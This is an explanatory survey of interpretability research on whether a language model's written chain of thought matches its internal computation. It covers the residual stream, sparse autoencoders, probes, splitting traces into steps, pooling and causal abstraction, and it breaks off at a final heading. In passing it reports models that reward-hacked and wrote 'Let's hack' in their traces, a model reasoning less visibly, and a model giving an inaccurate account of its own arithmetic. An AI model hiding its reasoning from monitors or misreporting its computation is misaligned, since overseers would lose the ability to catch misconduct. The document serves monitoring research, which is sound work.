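# Matching verbal reasoning steps to the internal computation of language models

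## How a language model computes and what it writes down

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It answers a question one small piece of text at a time, and many current models first write out reasoning, sometimes thousands of words of it, before the answer. People can read this reasoning, but they cannot read the computation behind it in the same way, because for every piece of text the network computes long lists of unlabeled numbers, layer by layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, try to work out which of those numbers correspond to which written sentences. This matters to AI companies because they check their models' behavior partly by reading what the models write before acting.

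### One token through the network

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Almost all leading models then process the tokens with a transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017. The transformer looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or list, of $d$ numbers. Small models have a $d$ in the hundreds, and in large ones it can reach the tens of thousands.

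The vector passes through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer contains an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. In symbols, leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ does this:

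$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

So the residual stream at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Much of interpretability depends on this fact, since it lets researchers ask how large a share one part of the network had in a result. The vector at one token position and one layer is an activation. (Some papers, among them *Beyond tokens* (2026), call it a hidden state and use "activation" more widely, for the output of any part of a layer.)

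Attention moves information between positions. Each attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head computes a "query" from the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from each position up to and including the current one. It compares the query with each key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current residual stream. At the word "it", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on the noun that "it" refers to, which brings information about that noun to the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to $d$ numbers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), MLPs often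 transform features of the text and retrieve facts, while attention heads route information between positions.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

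When a model with GPT-3's 96 layers writes 3,000 tokens, or perhaps 150 sentences, it computes 288,000 residual-stream vectors, each thousands of numbers long. This difference between the units of the explanation (sentences) and the units of the computation (vectors) is the granularity mismatch.

### Two routes to later positions

Computation at one position can affect later positions in two ways. The token written there becomes part of the input for everything that follows, and attention at later positions draws on the keys and values of all earlier ones. Software stores these keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. A person can read the tokens, but the cache contains only unlabelled numbers.

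The routes also differ in which layers they can reach. A head in layer 61 can use only what earlier positions had computed by the end of layer 60, so the cache carries information to later positions and higher layers but never to lower ones. Suppose a 96-layer model works out a subtotal in layer 60. The next position can use that subtotal through the cache from layer 61 on, which leaves 36 layers to work with it. The subtotal is available from the first layer only if the model writes it down. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a head therefore sometimes has to compute for itself something that earlier positions also compute, but in too late a layer for the head to use.

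A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of serial steps per token. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that such a network cannot solve problems that require more serial steps as the input grows. Writing down intermediate results removes that limit, because each new token gives the model another pass through all the layers.

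A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, which is very little compared with a vector of several thousand numbers. *KV-PRM* (2026) derives a bound on which the cache holds more information per position than text by a factor on the order of $d/\log|\mathcal{V}|$, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the vocabulary size. The derivation assumes that models store concepts as directions in the vector space. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that a computer could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. Both claims can be true because rebuilding the activations exactly requires the model's weights as well as the full text. A person who only reads the text cannot do this, so most of the cache's content is out of their reach.

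Some models may no longer send each vector through their layers only once. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, repeats a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each vector through the same layers more than once. This lets it take more serial steps before it has to write anything.

### Chain of thought, and why people read it

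A model's chain of thought, or trace, is the text it writes between the question and the final answer. At first, people got models to write one with an instruction such as "think step by step". Writing out the reasoning can improve accuracy greatly. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got 8.7% of a set of school arithmetic problems right when it answered directly and 84.6% when it wrote out its reasoning.

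Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write at length before they answer. The training mostly rewards the final result and leaves the trace ungraded. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the first results that convinced him this training would scale came in mid-2023.

A model's trace may contain things that its answer would not, because nobody rewards the trace for looking good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) uses this as one argument for trace-based oversight, in which a person or another model reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misconduct. This has worked in practice with models that exploited flaws in their training tasks and wrote "Let's hack" in their traces. The paper gives two reasons to expect models to reveal their reasoning in this way. On hard tasks, a transformer must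 use the text as working memory, for the architectural reason above. On easier tasks, models still tend to reason in writing, but only out of habit, which training could remove. The paper accepts that traces are incomplete and recommends reading them as one safety layer among others.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) says that the ability to identify aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm, is central to the company's safety cases, and that the company has so far relied partly on chains of thought for this. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent. Two months earlier, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers saw Astra doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

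A trace can be necessary for a computation without describing it. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the previous ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 needs the first five numbers to compute the sixth, but the list does not contain the formula. A second program could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but a reader who assumed these were the numbers used in the calculation would be wrong about all of them.

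### Features, superposition, sparse autoencoders and probes

Researchers need a unit smaller than the whole vector to describe what an activation contains. Most work now uses features instead of single neurons (the entries in the MLP's expanded list), because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one property, such as "this text is in French". Multiplying the activation by the direction (a dot product) gives the strength of the property, and adding more of the direction to the activation should push the output towards it. Barez and colleagues list concepts that don't fit this scheme and regard linear directions as a useful approximation.

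Superposition is the leading explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated features. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, and each neuron would take part in many of them. The features would interfere with each other slightly, but this is tolerable as long as few are active at once. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and neurons can come to respond to unrelated features for other reasons, even in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

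A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. Its encoder converts an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from $z$. Training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each entry of $z$ has its own direction in the decoder, which is the candidate feature. People or another language model then read the passages where the feature is most active and name it. These dictionaries have known faults. A feature for "starts with S" may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. When researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting points, often fewer than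 half of the features match, so it is risky to treat any one feature as a part of the model.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Researchers collect activations and label each one with the property, such as whether the sum the model has just written is correct, then train the probe to predict the label. If it does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and measure how much better the first does.

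### Reading an activation and changing it

A good probe or a well-named SAE feature can show that a model represents some information, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier calculation, and later layers may never use it. To find out, researchers change the activation, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes. They can delete a direction from the vector or use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another.

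Mehrafarin and colleagues used the second method on the arithmetic problems. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on each problem twice, once with a chain of thought and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the activation at a single token of the written reasoning into the same layer at the last position of the direct-answer run, and let the model continue. For 99.5% of the problems, copying at least one such activation led to the right answer, including some problems where the written reasoning had gone wrong.

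That figure is generous because one success per problem is enough, and a chain of 150 tokens with 16 tested layers allows 2,400 attempts. Some attempts also succeed simply because the transplant disturbs the model. When the experimenters replaced the activations that had worked with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% of the transplants still gave the right answer. The average success rate of a single transplant is more informative. It was about 20% in the early layers and 31% in the middle ones, against 8.7% with no transplant. So single activations contain much of what the model needs to solve the problem, sometimes when the text beside them is wrong. These results don't show whether the original run used that information, and where the chain ended in a wrong answer, something else evidently had more influence on the result.

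Interventions can also make a piece of information seem unimportant when the model normally uses it. If researchers delete the information and the output stays the same, the model may have held a second copy or computed the same result another way.

### Faithful and complete

Suppose Anna turns down a job in another city and says that the pay was too low. She would have gone for a higher salary, so her explanation is faithful, meaning that it states something that in fact caused the decision. It would have been unfaithful if she had been unwilling to go at any salary. But her mother was also ill, and Anna would have taken the job even at that pay if her mother had been well. Her explanation is incomplete because it leaves out this second cause. The employer who relies on it can correctly predict that a better offer would have changed her mind, but will be surprised when she accepts the old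 offer a year later, after her mother has recovered.

Usage of "faithfulness" varies. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a trace alone does not explain a model's output. They make completeness one of four conditions for faithfulness, but they require a trace to mention only the causally important computations rather than every internal computation. Using separate words for the two properties makes it possible to describe a trace as accurate but incomplete.

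In a model, the counterpart of the mother's illness is a decisive computation that the trace omits. A computation is decisive if altering it, with all else held fixed, would change the outcome. A trace could omit most of the 288,000 vectors in the earlier example without hurting a reader's understanding, so their number alone is not evidence that the reader misses anything important. An overseer can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with scale. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three cases: the trace omits the relevant information, the trace contains it in a form nobody can follow, or the trace is clear and the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. The granularity mismatch bears most directly on omission. It raises the questions of how researchers can match a written step to the computation it is supposed to describe, and whether someone who reads only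 the words misses mostly detail or misses the decisive computations.

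## What counts as a step, and what inside the model could correspond to it

To match a written step to a computation, researchers have to decide how much text makes up a step and which part of the network to compare it with. They have no agreed standard for either, and their choices affect what they find.

### Units of text and units of computation

The smallest unit of a trace is the token, but readers think in sentences, paragraphs, and sometimes episodes, which are stretches of work with a single purpose, such as making a plan. The idea of an episode comes from Alan Schoenfeld's research on how people solve mathematics problems. According to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), he used hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud to distinguish episodes of reading, analyzing, planning, implementing, exploring, and verifying. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy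 of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) applies his scheme to traces, using software to assign every sentence to an episode.

The units in the network are the activation at one position and layer, the features within that activation, and the circuit. A circuit is a set of features or network parts, usually spread over several positions and layers, that together perform a task such as adding two digits. Circuits have no marked boundaries, so researchers decide where one ends, usually by dropping whatever contributes too little to the task.

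Figures from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, make it possible to work out the size of the mismatch. They collected 20 traces on ten difficult mathematics problems from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 48-layer reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The average trace had 4,208 tokens in 144.2 sentences:

$$\frac{4208}{144.2} \approx 29.2 \text{ tokens per sentence}, \qquad 29.2 \times 48 \approx 1400 \text{ vectors per sentence}$$

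The whole trace comes to about 202,000 residual-stream vectors, and harder problems produce more. *TRACES* (2026) reports results for the same model on AIME, a demanding high-school competition, with steps that end at line breaks. The steps were about as long, at 28 tokens, but the average trace had 469 of them, or roughly 625,000 vectors.

### Four mismatches

The ratio of 1,400 to one reflects both the many tokens in a step and the many layers behind each token. The tokens in a sentence require different amounts of work, which a description of the whole sentence doesn't show. In "so its speed is 90 km/h", the model has to work out the 90, while "km/h" follows almost automatically from the wording of the problem.

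Layers are harder to account for because nothing in the text corresponds to them. A model might hold one candidate result in layer 20 and a different one in layer 40, and only the later one would appear in the text. Researchers also can't assume that any one layer contains what they are looking for. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to predict which of several plausible next tokens would most often lead to a right answer. Probes on the residual stream did well mainly in the middle-to-late layers.

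The third mismatch is that the network does many things at once, while the text reports them one after another. All the attention heads in a layer work simultaneously, so a model can retrieve two numbers at the same time, but a sentence has to mention one of them first. Even the written steps seldom form a single chain. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, turned traces into graphs by having a language model label, for every pair of steps, whether the later one depended on the earlier. The graphs branch, merge and return to earlier results. Their shape alone correctly predicted whether the answer was right in 65% to 71% of cases, up to 7.8 points better than a simple baseline. But the language model that labeled the steps was given only the text, so the graphs show how the written steps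 depend on one another and can't show what the network computed in parallel.

Finally, some of what a network represents has no word, or none that would appear in a trace. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a direction in activation space that encodes how common each token is. The researchers weakened this direction in a small Llama model on three school arithmetic problems. In one, the unmodified model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, which is a common token, and then left the birthday host out of its count. With the direction weakened, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and counted the host. The researchers offer the three cases only as illustrations. Still, the model's preference for common tokens affected its answer to this problem, and no one would expect a model to mention that preference in its written reasoning.

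### Where to cut the text

A short reasoning trace might read, "The train covers 180 km in 2 hours, so its speed is 90 km/h. Wait, it stopped for 30 minutes." After a blank line, it continues, "That leaves 1.5 hours, so its speed while moving was 120 km/h." Splitting this trace by sentence gives three steps. Splitting it at the blank line gives two, and the first contains both the mistake and its discovery. Splitting it at "Wait" also gives two, but the first contains only the mistake, and the second contains both the discovery and the correction. The text that a researcher identifies as the step that corrected the answer therefore depends on how the trace was split.

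Most researchers split reasoning into steps at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). This takes little effort, but the result depends on how a model formats its text. A model that uses single line breaks will appear to take fewer and longer steps. Code and algebra tend to contain blank lines in the middle of a thought, so *Reasoning Jury* counts a blank line as a boundary only if a sentence has just ended.

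*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also uses blank lines to divide reasoning into steps, and acknowledges that there is little direct evidence for any way of doing so. Two papers test how well blank lines separate thoughts. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), three language models compared about 35 tokens on either side of 400 blank lines from two collections of traces. By majority vote, they judged that the thought changed at 33.5% of the blank lines in one collection and 28.0% in the other. Between the start and the end of a single step, it changed in only 2.5% and 1.0% of cases. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that 82.2% of paragraphs contained just one kind of mental process. So splitting at blank lines sometimes puts two thoughts in one step, but much more often it divides one thought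 into several steps.

Splitting traces at sentences instead of blank lines produces more units that contain a single process. On 100 traces from the same study, it raised the share of such units from 73.2% to 89.0%, and the number of units per trace from 112 to 182. Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences partly because paragraphs are more likely to mix several steps. Others choose them to save computation, as Walker and Ewetz (2025) do in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. However, a derivation spread over six sentences becomes six units, so it counts six times in any tally of what the model does in its trace. The tallies in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* shifted accordingly.

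A third method splits the text at words that usually signal a turn. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) starts a new segment at "Wait", "Alternatively" and similar openings. Banfi and colleagues use "Therefore", "However" and "Finally", then merge fragments shorter than 100 characters, which can absorb a brief but important remark into an adjacent segment. *ATTNPO* (2026) has separate word lists for doubt, progress and summary. It keeps segments that open with doubt separate from the preceding text because it aims to penalise needless re-checking. All these methods miss changes of direction that have no signal word, and they record a change when the model writes a word such as "Wait" without changing direction.

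The choice of unit can also favor one attribution method over another. *Tokengeist* (2026) traced which parts of a conversation had influenced a model's output. Switching from sentences to single words helped one method find many more of the true sources but made another perform worse.

Banfi and colleagues report 91.5% agreement between their boundaries and those chosen by GPT-5 Mini. Like the other checks, this compares one reading of the text with another. *TRACES* mentions an alternative that uses the model's own computation, by cutting where the model is uncertain about the next token. It criticises this method because the cuts often separate equations that belong to one step. This suggests that the points where a model is most uncertain often fall in the middle of what people would call a step.

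### Single tokens that change the outcome

Researchers can measure how much a token matters by sampling many continuations from just before and just after it. If $p_t$ is the share of continuations sampled after token $t$ that reach the right answer, a large difference between $p_{t-1}$ and $p_t$ means that token $t$ changed the model's chance of answering correctly.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call these forking tokens. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks, trying other likely tokens at every position. The range of likely final answers changed abruptly at some point in 27% to 43% of the mathematics and knowledge questions, but never in a simple task about coin flips. Some forks were easy to understand, as in a question about an actress where the right answer was the most likely until the model wrote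 the name "Mia Sara", after which it almost always gave the wrong one. Other forks looked trivial, as in a problem about electricity costs where the most likely answer was \$3,528 or \$504 depending on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls tokens "pivotal" if they greatly change the chance of success, by 0.2 or more in its example. In that example, GPT-4o starts a mathematics problem with a 31% chance of solving it. The chance rises sharply when the model writes "negative", although "product" was twice as likely, and falls again when the model writes "(a)" instead of the much more likely "(b)".

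Such tokens can be hard to recover from. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden drops in the chance of success in seven models. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 60% of the time when it restarted a failed school arithmetic problem just before the first such drop, but 23% of the time when it restarted just after, with only that one token added. These figures come from fresh samples, so the difference isn't just due to chance variation in the samples used to identify the tokens.

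The same paper contains a result that is hard to accept. It classifies between 9% and 48% of the drops, depending on the model, as "deterministic", meaning that the model was at least 99% certain to write the token. But the chance of success before a token is just the average over everything the model might write next:

$$p_{t-1} = \sum_v \pi(v)\, p_t(v)$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability of writing token $v$, and $p_t(v)$ is the chance of success after it. Writing a token with a probability of 0.99 can lower the chance of success by at most 0.01, and Ko and colleagues count only drops of more than 0.1. The deterministic drops are therefore probably noise, which can easily arise with 64 samples at each of thousands of positions. Training on these tokens also helped the models less than training on the others.

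A token can fork the outcome only if the model could plausibly have written something else, so measuring the model's uncertainty is a way to look for forks that takes little compute. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured uncertainty as entropy, $H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$, for over a million tokens from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. Half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model was almost certain what to write. The top fifth were above 0.672, about as uncertain as a coin toss between two tokens. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" had some of the highest averages. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) picks branching points by the model's confidence. The most common were symbols such as "=" and "-", and 83% fell inside a key reasoning step or right after it.

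Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to a token's importance, since a model can be uncertain between "but" and "however" when the choice makes no difference. Yang and colleagues sampled positions from the most uncertain 5% and let the model continue 128 times from each plausible token. The best and worst tokens differed by 7.3 percentage points on average, though the real difference is probably smaller, because picking the extremes of several noisy estimates exaggerates the gap. *TIDE* (2026) finds more important tokens by combining uncertainty with a second signal. Disturbing the 5% of tokens with the highest scores lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 3.2 points for a random 5%.

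A sentence's influence may therefore come entirely from one token, and a reader can't tell which, because the text shows only the branch the model took. Forks also account for only part of what determines the answer. If a model is certain to write 120 as its subtotal, there is no fork at that token, but changing the computation that produced the 120 would still change the answer.

### Turning many activations into one

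Once researchers have chosen a step, they still have one activation per token and usually want one per step. If $h_i$ is the activation at the step's $i$-th token in some layer, and the step has $N$ tokens, the common forms of pooling are:

$$\text{mean: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_i h_i \qquad \text{last token: } h_N \qquad \text{attention: } \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The maximum applies to each entry or feature separately. In attention pooling, the weights are $\alpha_i = e^{q \cdot h_i} / \sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}$, where $q$ is a vector trained together with the probe (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). *PoolBench* (2026) lists many other variants, such as averaging only over nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

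Suppose a step has 30 tokens. Feature A stands for "this contradicts the earlier result" and fires once, with a strength of 9.0. Feature B stands for "this is about trains" and has a strength of 0.5 at every token. The mean of A is 9.0/30 = 0.3 and the mean of B is 0.5, so averaging makes the step look mostly about trains. The result also depends on how the researcher divides the text into steps. In a 10-token step, the same firing would give A a mean of 0.9, higher than B's 0.5.

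Taking the maximum recovers A, with 9.0 against 0.5. But it also recovers a feature C that fires at 9.0 whenever the word "Wait" appears, whether or not the model then reconsiders anything. Longer steps are also more likely to contain a high value. Using only the last token misses A unless a later position has picked up the information through attention. Attention pooling can learn to find A. If $q$ scores the important token 5 points above the others, that token gets 84% of the weight and A comes out at about 7.5. But attention pooling can also learn to find C if "Wait" happens to go with the right label in the training examples.

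*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) documents a case of dilution. Researchers gave a model the same text twice, ending once in "Yes" and once in "No", and compared the activations averaged over all tokens. Tokens cannot affect the activations of earlier tokens, so only the last token's activations differed, and the difference between the two means was that difference divided by the number of tokens. For film reviews, which had a median length of about 195 tokens, averaging made the difference about 195 times smaller. It still pointed in the same direction, so the information survived, but a method that ranks features by strength would have missed it.

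No form of pooling is best in every case. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics, while the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum did worse than the last token in all six comparisons. However, the researchers had fitted their directions to last-token activations, so the results don't show how the maximum would do with directions fitted to every token.

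### Where a step's computation happens

Every form of pooling within a step assumes that the computation behind the step happens at the step's own tokens. This is slightly wrong because a transformer's activations at one position produce the next token, so the model selects the first word of a sentence at the last token of the previous one. In the train example, it selects "Wait" at the full stop after "90 km/h". A researcher who pools only over "Wait, it stopped for 30 minutes" leaves out the computation that led the model to backtrack and includes the computation that produces the first word of the next sentence.

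The relevant computation can also happen much further from the step. A model may have computed a result many sentences earlier and copy it from the cache when writing it down, or it may do arithmetic internally while copying out an unrelated sentence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each activation at a step's own tokens already holds a compressed version of the preceding text, so a probe that succeeds on a step may be reading something the model worked out before the step began.

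Reasoning also does not always go wrong where the mistake appears in the text. In one trace from Ko and colleagues, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, but the arithmetic error, the number 443, was at neither token. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) measured how importance was spread over the text when a model reasoned in prose and then chose a code from a large set. For the choice of the code's chapter, about half of the importance was in a suffix outside the prose, and most of the rest was at the token where the decision occurred and the three tokens before it. In such a case, searching only one sentence could miss about half of the importance, even if it was the right sentence.

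## When a verbal description is true of a computation

Once researchers have picked a step and the activations that might correspond to it, they need a way to tell whether the words are true of those activations. For example, "Add a and b, then add c" implies that some activation holds the sum of a and b.

The usual approach is causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. Roughly, a description is true if changing a quantity in the description and changing the corresponding activations in the network always lead to the same result. A description can meet this standard even if it leaves out nearly everything the network does.

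### Swapping a sum between two runs

Researchers start by rewriting the description as a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Here the variables are the inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, the intermediate sum $S = a + b$, and the output $S + c$. They then propose an alignment. It gives each variable $X$ its own set of activations, $\Pi_X$, and a function $\tau_X$ that translates the values of those activations into a value of $X$. The description ignores all other activations. The high-level model $H$ is an abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every change that sets some aligned activations $I$ to values $i$,

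$$\tau(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

For a verbal description to be true of a computation, two procedures must give the same answer. In the first, a researcher changes the network, runs it, and translates the result into the terms of the description. In the second, the researcher translates first and then makes the change in the description.

The new values usually come from a second run of the same network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls this an interchange intervention and illustrates it with a network that adds three digits. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). The researcher copies the activation that supposedly holds $a + b$ from the source run into the base run and lets the base run finish. If the description is right, the output should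 be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 is encouraging, but this pair of inputs can't settle the matter. Each source number is exactly three larger than its counterpart, so a location that held $b + c$ or $a + c$ would also give 12. With (2, 4, 7) as the source, every possibility leads to a different output:

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
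| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $a$ | 9 | 7 |
| $b$ | 9 | 8 |
| $c$ | 9 | 10 |
| $a + b$ | 12 | 9 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 11 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 12 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 13 |

For this reason the prediction has to hold for all pairs of inputs. Real networks seldom manage that, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. For a set $D$ of pairs, each with a base $x$ and a source $x'$:

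$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x') \in D} \left[\,N_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \Pi_X(x')}(x) = H_{X \leftarrow X(x')}(x)\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

A swap reveals more than a probe or an attribution score. A probe might read $a + b$ from a location that the network never uses. An attribution score could show that the location matters, but not that it holds a sum or which numbers were added. Geiger and colleagues also applied their method to Google's early language model BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model got 88% of a difficult test set right, and the swaps showed that it partly followed the step-by-step logical procedure that had produced the correct labels. A weaker network, which got 46% right, showed no sign of that procedure.

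### Finding the directions that hold a variable

Early tests of this kind swapped whole neurons or whole vectors. They can reject a true description, because networks often spread a variable over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output "true" only if both are true. Its hidden layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. The network then adds the two hidden values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero, which gives the correct answer for every pair of inputs.

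A researcher can test whether the first hidden neuron holds the first input by using (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. If it does, replacing the neuron's base value with its source value should change the output to "true". The swap raises the value from −0.34 to 0.60, but the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network still outputs "false". If the researcher undoes the rotation before the swap and restores it afterwards, the total becomes 0.08 and the network outputs "true". The network holds the two inputs separately, each along a direction that spans both neurons.

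In a large model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that the 2023 paper introduces, learns it. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position, and the number $k$ of directions that the variable may occupy. If the rows of $R_k$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length one, the swap replaces the base activation $h_x$ with

$$h' = h_x + R_k^\top R_k\,(h_{x'} - h_x)$$

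In distributed alignment search (DAS), each swap copies the source's values along the chosen directions and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Training adjusts the directions, but not the network's weights, so that the outputs after swaps match the high-level model's predictions as often as possible. The researcher then measures the rate of matches, called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), on pairs kept out of training. Because DAS needs the description from the start, it can only locate variables that someone has already thought of.

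A description of a computation can be wrong even when its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether a sentence still holds when one word replaces another, as when "mammal" replaces "dog". Distributed alignment search (DAS) found directions that seemed to encode whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 100%. Closer inspection showed that these directions encoded the identities of the two words, which the model had not yet compared. The IIA was still perfect because swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation between them.

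The same thing could happen with "add a and b, then add c". A location that holds $a$ and $b$ side by side passes every test for $a + b$, even though the model hasn't added them yet. To check whether it has, the researcher has to look for a smaller set of directions in that location where a swap changes $a$ alone. If the base is (1, 2, 3), the source is (2, 4, 7) and such a swap gives 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, the location holds the two numbers separately and the model adds them later.

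### Did the model carry the one?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give an example where a model's description of its computation can be compared with the computation itself. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to give 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

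Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how the model added 36 and 59, and found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feeding into a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other worked out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 feeding into one for "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95, the only number ending in 5 that lies within five of 92. Lindsey and colleagues say the model's explanation of its arithmetic differs from this computation because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic by a separate process.

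The model's claim that the 5 came from adding 6 and 9 is better supported than the other claims in its account. The feature for "6 plus 9" also fires in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998, as the account predicts. This result supports the claim about the last digit, though it comes from one swap in a different prompt and doesn't show whether the model ever represented the full 15.

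If the model had used a carry, copying in its value from a sum without one, such as 30 + 41, should lower the answer to 85. Lindsey and colleagues don't report this swap, and their graph suggests there may be nothing to copy, because the rough estimate already includes what a carry would add. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, contains the corresponding test for two open models. In its example, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, so removing the carry should change 42 to 32. The best method reached an IIA of 65% on Llama 3.1 8B and 44% on Google's smaller Gemma 2. On school science questions, DAS reached 84% and 88% on the same models when used to find their representation of the right answer's position among the choices.

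These scores depend on the choice of pairs. If both sums involve a carry, the description predicts no change, and a location that holds no information will pass the test. *MIB* also discards every pair in which the model gets a sum wrong, so its scores can't show what a model does when it makes a mistake, which is often what an overseer most wants to know.

So the model was probably right about where its 5 came from but probably wrong about how it got its 9. It gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation isn't a chain of thought, but researchers can test a sentence in a chain of thought the same way.

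### When any network matches any algorithm

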